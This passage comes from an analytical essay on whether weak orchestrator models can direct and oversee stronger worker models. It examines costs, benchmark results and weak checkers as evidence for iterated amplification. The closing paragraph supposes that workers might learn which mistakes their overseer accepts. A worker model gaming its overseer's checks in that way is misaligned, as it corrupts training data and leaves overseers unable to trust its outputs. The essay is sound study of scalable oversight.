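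But those systems also use more tokens overall. Kim and colleagues report an overhead of 285% for teams with a central orchestrator, so these teams use 3.85 times as much as a single agent. The overhead is described in places as messages, turns or tokens, so this is only a rough guide to cost. Anthropic also reports that teams use about fifteen times as many tokens as chats. Suppose a team does use 3.85 times as many tokens as the strong model would alone, and its weak model costs a twelfth as much per token. The team then becomes more expensive than the strong model alone if the strong model processes more than about a fifth of the team's tokens.

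Tools can cost money too. Jiang and colleagues exclude tool and coordination costs because these came to less than 5% of model costs. But Anthropic charges a cent per web search, so twenty searches would cost 20 cents, which is more than the whole strong-over-weak team costs in the uncached example.

### Time and hardware

A faster planner saves little time, and a cheaper one saves little money, because the planner writes only a small share of the output. In the example, it writes 1,000 of the team's 6,000 output tokens. If both models write equally fast, even an instant planner would cut writing time by only about a sixth, and it would not reduce the time the executor spends waiting for tools. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that writes up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. Using it for the executor would save the most time but would also double the largest part of the bill.

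Anthropic also gives a 50% discount on requests that can wait. A planner that writes one plan per task could use the discount for thousands of tasks at once. An executor can't easily use it, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

Developers who run open models on their own hardware pay for time instead of tokens. For these models, Jiang and colleagues calculate the cost of a role as

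$$C_i = \frac{\text{number of GPUs} \times \text{hourly price} \times \text{hours reserved}}{\text{tasks completed}}.$$

At $1.87 an hour each, four Nvidia H100 processors cost $7.48 an hour whether they handle one task or a thousand. Each task costs 1.9 times as much when tasks run one at a time as when a thousand run in parallel. A small orchestrator on its own hardware can therefore waste money while it waits for a strong worker, unless it has other tasks to direct.

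Self-hosting saves the most when it replaces an expensive executor. In AgentCARD's top-scoring team on FinanceBench, the small Qwen3.5 model planned for the larger one, at a cost of 0.9 cents per task. Using Opus 4.6 in both roles cost 23 times as much, mainly because the larger Qwen3.5 model was also cheap to run.

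## Do these results show that weak orchestrators can harness stronger workers?

ToolOrchestra's small trained model, with GPT-5 among its workers, scored slightly higher than GPT-5 with ordinary tools, at about a third of the cost. This looks like early support for iterated amplification, in which a limited overseer directs more capable models. But the benchmark result supports that conclusion only if five premises hold:

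1. The orchestrator is weaker than its best worker at the task.
2. The team beats that worker working alone.
3. The team wins because the orchestrator splits the task and combines the results well. Choosing among models, making extra attempts or having extra tools doesn't explain the gain.
4. The orchestrator can tell when a stronger worker is wrong.
5. The orchestrator learned to do this without answer keys for tasks beyond its overseers.

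There is less evidence for the later items on the list. A company that only wants cheaper answers doesn't need the last three, so an orchestrator can be a good product and still provide little evidence about amplification.

### Whether the orchestrator is really weaker

Before Su and colleagues trained it to become Orchestrator-8B, Qwen3-8B was far weaker than GPT-5. With ordinary tools and no other models to call, Qwen3-8B answered 4.7% of the HLE questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 35.1%. Their scores were 26.5% and 74.0% on FRAMES, and 40.7% and 77.7% on τ²-Bench.

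Training might have taught the small model both to delegate problems and to solve them itself. Running Orchestrator-8B without its stronger workers would test this directly, but the main results don't include that test.

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-or-Conquer?*, ran a similar test on older models. They trained Vicuna-13B, an open model, to split questions into subquestions for GPT-3.5-Turbo, then had the trained model answer questions itself. Learning to split questions had made it much worse at answering them. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, it got 6.0% right, while an untrained copy got 28.4% with the same subquestions.

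Orchestrator-8B may have gained more ability from training than Vicuna did, because it was trained on whole tasks and Vicuna only on writing subquestions. But it would have to improve about sevenfold on HLE to match GPT-5 working alone. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored only 14.0% with the same tools, so it is fairly safe to assume that Orchestrator-8B is weaker than GPT-5.

### Whether the team beats its best worker

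Orchestrator-8B beat GPT-5 by 2.3 points on the 824 questions in FRAMES. If the two systems made their mistakes independently, chance could produce a gap of about four points in either direction. Orchestrator-8B also led by similar margins on the other two benchmarks, so luck is a less likely explanation, but the lead is still small.

If a weak orchestrator matched the stronger worker's solo performance at a third of the cost, that would count as harnessing the worker. But amplification requires better answers than the worker gives alone, and there is only narrow support for the premise that a weak orchestrator can get them.

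A weak orchestrator without special training can do much worse. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave ten orchestrators the same pool of six cheap workers, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The orchestrators couldn't use tools or answer questions themselves, and the software hid part of the task material from them. Most were probably stronger than their workers. The likely exception is Qwen3-30B-A3B, which wasn't tested alone. A newer model of similar size, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, averaged 20.2 alone, compared with 24.4 for GPT-5-mini.

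| Task | Best worker alone | Team under Qwen3-30B-A3B | Team under GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult mathematics | 31.6 | 69.0 | 83.0 |
| Finding and downloading the right files | 45.7 | 21.7 | 87.8 |
| Answering questions about many documents | 20.1 | 21.6 | 48.8 |
| Reviewing research papers | 68.6 | 50.7 | 77.2 |
| Finding the cause of a software failure | 3.2 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Directing helpers in a treasure hunt | 2.1 | 0.0 | 10.3 |
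| Writing long surveys | 33.4 | 26.9 | 48.2 |
| Filling in tables from web research | 8.1 | 11.3 | 38.7 |

With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the orchestrator, the team did worse than the best single worker on five of the eight tasks. It won by a large margin only in mathematics, where each worker alone solved less than a third of the problems. Gao and colleagues rate the orchestrator's view of the task as high there, so the orchestrator may have done much of the reasoning itself and passed it to a worker in the brief.

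Xiong and colleagues found a similar weakness in GLM-4.7-Flash, the lowest-scoring of their twelve managers. It completed 34.5% of the requests, while Gemma-4-31B completed 56.6% with the same workers, a team built mostly on Gemma-4-31B itself. GLM-4.7-Flash often created image or audio workers that never opened an image or audio file.

Unlike Orchestrator-8B, these orchestrators were not trained for the role. A weak model can apparently learn enough from such training to match a strong worker, but it can't be relied on to match one without it.

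### What else could produce the gain

A team can beat its best worker without dividing tasks well. GPT-5 with tools missed about 65 of every 100 HLE questions. To match Orchestrator-8B's score, a team needs to get only two of those right. It might do so because another model happens to answer correctly or because GPT-5 succeeds on a second try.

Three control runs would help separate these explanations. Each should use the same tools as the full team.

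| Control run | What happens | What it would mean if the control matched the full team |
|---|---|---|
| Router only | The orchestrator picks one model for each question and returns its answer | Choosing the right model explains the gain |
| Unchanged question | The orchestrator calls workers as often as usual, but each gets the user's question word for word | The orchestrator's subquestions and briefs add nothing |
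| Repeated sampling | The strongest worker answers the question repeatedly until it has spent the team's budget, and the most common answer wins | Extra attempts explain the gain |

If $T$ is the full team's score and $R$, $U$ and $S$ are the scores of the three controls in the order of the table, a reasonable estimate of what splitting and combining add is

$$T - \max(R, U, S).$$

Suppose the worker alone scores 35, the controls score 38, 40 and 39, and the team scores 44. The team beats its worker by nine points, but splitting and combining account for only four of them.

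The way a control picks its final answer also affects the comparison. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes a common problem with repeated sampling, in which a model produces a correct answer among its attempts but the system fails to identify it. A poor selection rule would make extra attempts look less useful than they are and make the orchestrator look better than it is.

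Gao and colleagues ran some controls of this kind, with GPT-5.4 as orchestrator. In one, GPT-5-mini made several attempts and the system kept the best. In another, all six workers answered and voted.

| Task | GPT-5-mini alone | Best of several attempts | Vote among six models | Team under GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many documents | 18.2 | 20.7 | 34.9 | 48.8 |
| Software failures | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
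| Long surveys | 33.4 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 48.2 |
| Web research | 6.3 | 17.7 | 26.7 | 38.7 |

Voting produced 63% of the team's improvement over GPT-5-mini on web research and 55% on the document questions, but only 23% on the surveys and none on the software failures. Orchestration therefore seems to add gains beyond those from voting. But the orchestrator, GPT-5.4, is stronger than its workers, and the comparison doesn't include GPT-5.4 working alone.

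Gao and colleagues also let Claude Haiku 4.5 work alone on the same budget as a team it directed. Haiku raised its survey score from 26.2 to 31.3 by reflecting on the survey and revising it, while the team scored 40.5. The team also did better on the document questions and web research, but not on the software failures. These results make extra spending a less likely explanation for the team's advantage. However, the team could use other models, such as GPT-5-mini, so choosing among models could still explain part of the gap.

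Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of a weak splitter. GPT-3.5 was the only worker and had no tools, so neither a choice of models nor extra tools could account for the results. Besides GSM8K, they used DROP, which asks questions about a passage, and Bamboogle, whose questions require combining two facts.

| Who split the question for GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20.3 | 46.5 | 49.6 |
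| Vicuna-13B, untrained | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna-13B, trained | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 itself | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |

On GSM8K, even the untrained Vicuna's subquestions tripled the score, although many of them were unhelpful. Most of that gain probably came from making GPT-3.5 write out intermediate steps. On DROP, the untrained model's subquestions barely helped, while the trained model's added almost nine points, so splitting the question well clearly mattered there.

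But GPT-3.5 did just as well on DROP when it split the questions itself. Using the trained Vicuna cut the estimated cost from $1.69 to $1.02, which satisfies the definition of harnessing, but it gave GPT-3.5 no ability it didn't already have.

The benefit also shrank with a stronger worker. In a separate test, replacing the untrained splitter with a trained one raised GPT-3.5's scores by 9.5 points on GSM8K and 14.6 on DROP, but GPT-4's by only 3.0 and 1.6. GPT-4 had little room to improve on GSM8K, where it already scored 88.5 with the untrained splitter, but it had more room on DROP, where it started from 79.4. If this pattern holds for harder tasks, it is a problem for amplification, whose workers get stronger every round while the overseer stays the same.

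### Whether a weaker model can catch a stronger one's mistakes

Jiang and colleagues added a third role to their planner–executor teams, a verifier that reads the plan before the executor starts. It checks whether the plan covers the whole request, whether the executor can carry out each step, and whether earlier steps produce the results that later steps rely on. If it finds a specific defect, the planner revises the plan, up to twice. In the tests on the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas, the executor was MiniMax-M2.7.

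| Planner | No verifier | GLM-5.1 verifies | GPT-5.4 verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4 improved GLM-5.1's plans by almost 14 points. When the roles were reversed, GLM-5.1's objections made GPT-5.4's plans worse, and accuracy fell by five points.

A simple calculation shows how a checker can do harm. Let $p$ be the share of plans that are good, $a$ the share of good plans that the checker wrongly rejects, and $b$ the share of bad plans that it catches. If half of all revisions turn a good plan bad or a bad plan good, checking changes the share of good plans by

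$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-p)\,b - p\,a\right].$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, the checker adds three points when 60% of the plans are good, but subtracts one point at 80% and three points at 90%. It helps only while $p$ is below $b/(a+b)$, which here is 75%. A checker with fixed error rates can therefore help a weak planner and harm a strong one.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth adding only when it could plan better than the planner. On FinanceBench, adding Qwen3.5-27B to check MiniMax's plans raised accuracy from 53.3% to 62.7%, which fits this conclusion because Qwen appears to be the better planner there. But the evidence covers only a handful of combinations on two benchmarks, which is not much support for a general rule.

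The experiment also isn't quite a case of a weak model checking a strong one. GLM-5.1 was a worse planner for MiniMax than GPT-5.4 was, but it scored slightly higher when each model did both the planning and the executing, at 72.4% to 70.7%. And the verifier judged plans, whereas an orchestrator mostly judges finished work, which may come with test results or sources that make mistakes easier to find.

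SwarmBench comes closer to measuring that. Gao and colleagues had a language model read the records of each run and score the orchestrator separately on splitting the task, delegating the parts and combining the results. Orchestrators scored lowest overall on combining, and weaker ones did especially badly at it. Under the scoring instructions, an orchestrator gets a lower score if it ignores a report or trusts one worker despite conflicting evidence.

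These scores correlated fairly well with a human's, at 0.73 to 0.79. But they measure how carefully the orchestrator behaved, and the judge's instructions are to disregard whether the final answer was correct. An orchestrator could compare its workers' reports carefully, choose the wrong one and still score well.

Other research on checking is consistent with this. *Variation in Verification* (2025) kept GPT-4o as the checker and varied the model that wrote the answers. Checking helped most when the answers came from weak to medium models. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

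In theory, a model can recognise correct answers that it can't produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for models that score an answer by how much training has increased their probability of writing it. If training raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to three in a billion, the increase is enough to mark the answer as good, but the model will still almost never write it.

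The paper illustrates this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Finding one can be very hard, but checking a proposed route is easy. Many tasks people would like to delegate can't be checked so easily.

Several weak checkers might do better than one. If five checkers are each right 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 76% of the time. But models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the checkers make. According to *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, checking can also take more compute than producing the answers.

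*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proposes a different remedy, in which a weak checker scores each answer and a policy uses the score to accept the answer, reject it or send it to a stronger checker. This suits an orchestrator that can run a program's tests or ask an expert about doubtful cases. It doesn't help when no available checker can judge the answer.

Defenders of amplification could fairly object that none of these experiments lets the checker ask other copies of the model to examine parts of an answer, as amplification's overseer can. A better test would let GLM-5.1 question several copies of GPT-5.4 about a disputed step before deciding whether to reject the plan.

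### Learning without an answer key

ToolOrchestra's rewards depended on known answers. Su and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the orchestrator's answers, such as names and dates, with an answer key. They also discarded any invented practice tasks that existing models kept failing, so none of the remaining ones were beyond the models of the day.

The orchestrator is graded against the answer key, and it can also learn from the key which worker to rely on. Suppose two workers disagree about a chemistry question that the orchestrator can't follow. If GPT-5's answer matches the key in hundreds of similar disputes, the orchestrator learns to rely on GPT-5 for chemistry without learning any chemistry. Amplification starts from tasks for which nobody has an answer key, so the overseer needs another way to decide which worker to believe.

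The Conductor and Weak-for-Strong also learned from known answers. AOrchestra's small model instead learned by copying a stronger model's decisions. A human overseer wouldn't have that guidance on tasks beyond human ability.

Skills learned on gradable tasks might still carry over to tasks that nobody can grade. Orchestrator-8B did improve on benchmarks quite unlike its training tasks. To test this, researchers could train an orchestrator only on questions that non-experts can grade, then try it on questions that only experts can grade. If it still relied on the right workers, the lack of an answer key would matter less.

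Another reply is that people could teach the orchestrator to split tasks by example. Wu and colleagues' results give this some support, because they found that splitting was easier to learn than solving. They reasoned that solving takes a lot of knowledge, while splitting mostly requires understanding the question. A model doesn't need to know either player's age to split "who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" into a question about each player's age and a comparison.

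One copy of Vicuna was trained to imitate GPT-3.5's subquestions and another to imitate its answers. The first wrote subquestions about as well as GPT-3.5, but the second was much worse than GPT-3.5 at answering them.

| Split by | Solved by | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Trained Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Trained Vicuna | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

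The splitter in this table learned without an answer key. When Wu and colleagues used a key to remove examples that led to wrong answers, its scores rose by less than three points. Splitting also carried over to new tasks better than solving did. A splitter trained on GSM8K with a key scored 51.1 on DROP, while a solver trained the same way scored 8.0. The real difference may be smaller, since the solvers sometimes gave the answer to a subquestion as their final answer.

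However, the splitter learned from GPT-3.5, the stronger model that it later directed. Wu and colleagues suggest that splitting is "easy to distill but difficult to acquire". Vicuna split questions badly without that training. For example, when the question was how many field goals two football teams had kicked in the first half, its subquestions were which teams had played and who was leading at the end.

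A person could easily have taught Vicuna to ask better questions about football. In amplification, the overseer is meant to provide the examples for this kind of teaching. But Wu and colleagues' prompt allowed at most three subquestions, and most people can see how to divide such problems. The experiment can't show whether people could provide good examples for problems they don't understand.

Some knowledge about how to split work is also specific to the task. Gao and colleagues turned GPT-5.4's past runs into written advice for other orchestrators. Advice from web-research tasks raised the web-research score of Haiku's team from 19.1 to 23.6, but advice from the document questions lowered it to 11.4. For writing surveys, advice from every task they tried helped at least a little.

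A good split may depend on the worker as well. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) compares two ways of training a splitter for systems that work out a program from sample inputs and outputs. One version learns only from example splits. The other also gets a reward based on how the solver responds to its proposed subgoals, which makes training take about 30% longer. The paper's subtitle refers to cases when "Dividing Requires Knowing How to Conquer". An overseer who doesn't know which tasks are easy or hard for a stronger model may therefore need feedback from that model to divide work well. In programming by example, the finished program can be checked against the sample outputs, but an overseer of open-ended research wouldn't have that check.

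### Why a higher score isn't enough for trust

Orchestrator-8B got 37.1% of the HLE questions right. Su and colleagues can tell which answers are right because they have the answer key. Someone who asks it a question whose answer nobody knows needs to know whether that particular response is reliable, and can't learn much about that from an average score.

Suppose an orchestrator accepts 90% of its worker's correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If a share $p$ of the worker's answers are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

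$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.3\,(1-p)}.$$

| Worker's answers that are correct | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 80% | 92% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 43% |

The orchestrator's approval is a good sign that an answer is right on familiar tasks, but on tasks where the worker is usually wrong, most approved answers are wrong too. Without an answer key, nobody knows which row applies, or whether the orchestrator still catches 70% of mistakes when the questions get harder.

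A weak orchestrator can make a system easier to trust in a way that no score measures. People can read its subquestions and briefs, and may notice that they leave out an obvious risk. But sensible subquestions don't guarantee true answers, and a reader who can't judge the workers' reports still has to trust them without being able to check them.

These benchmarks also can't show how workers would change if they learned from the orchestrator's decisions, and perhaps discovered which mistakes it accepts. With the figures above, about one in thirteen accepted answers would be wrong even if the worker were right 80% of the time, and amplification would train the next model on those mistakes as if they were correct.
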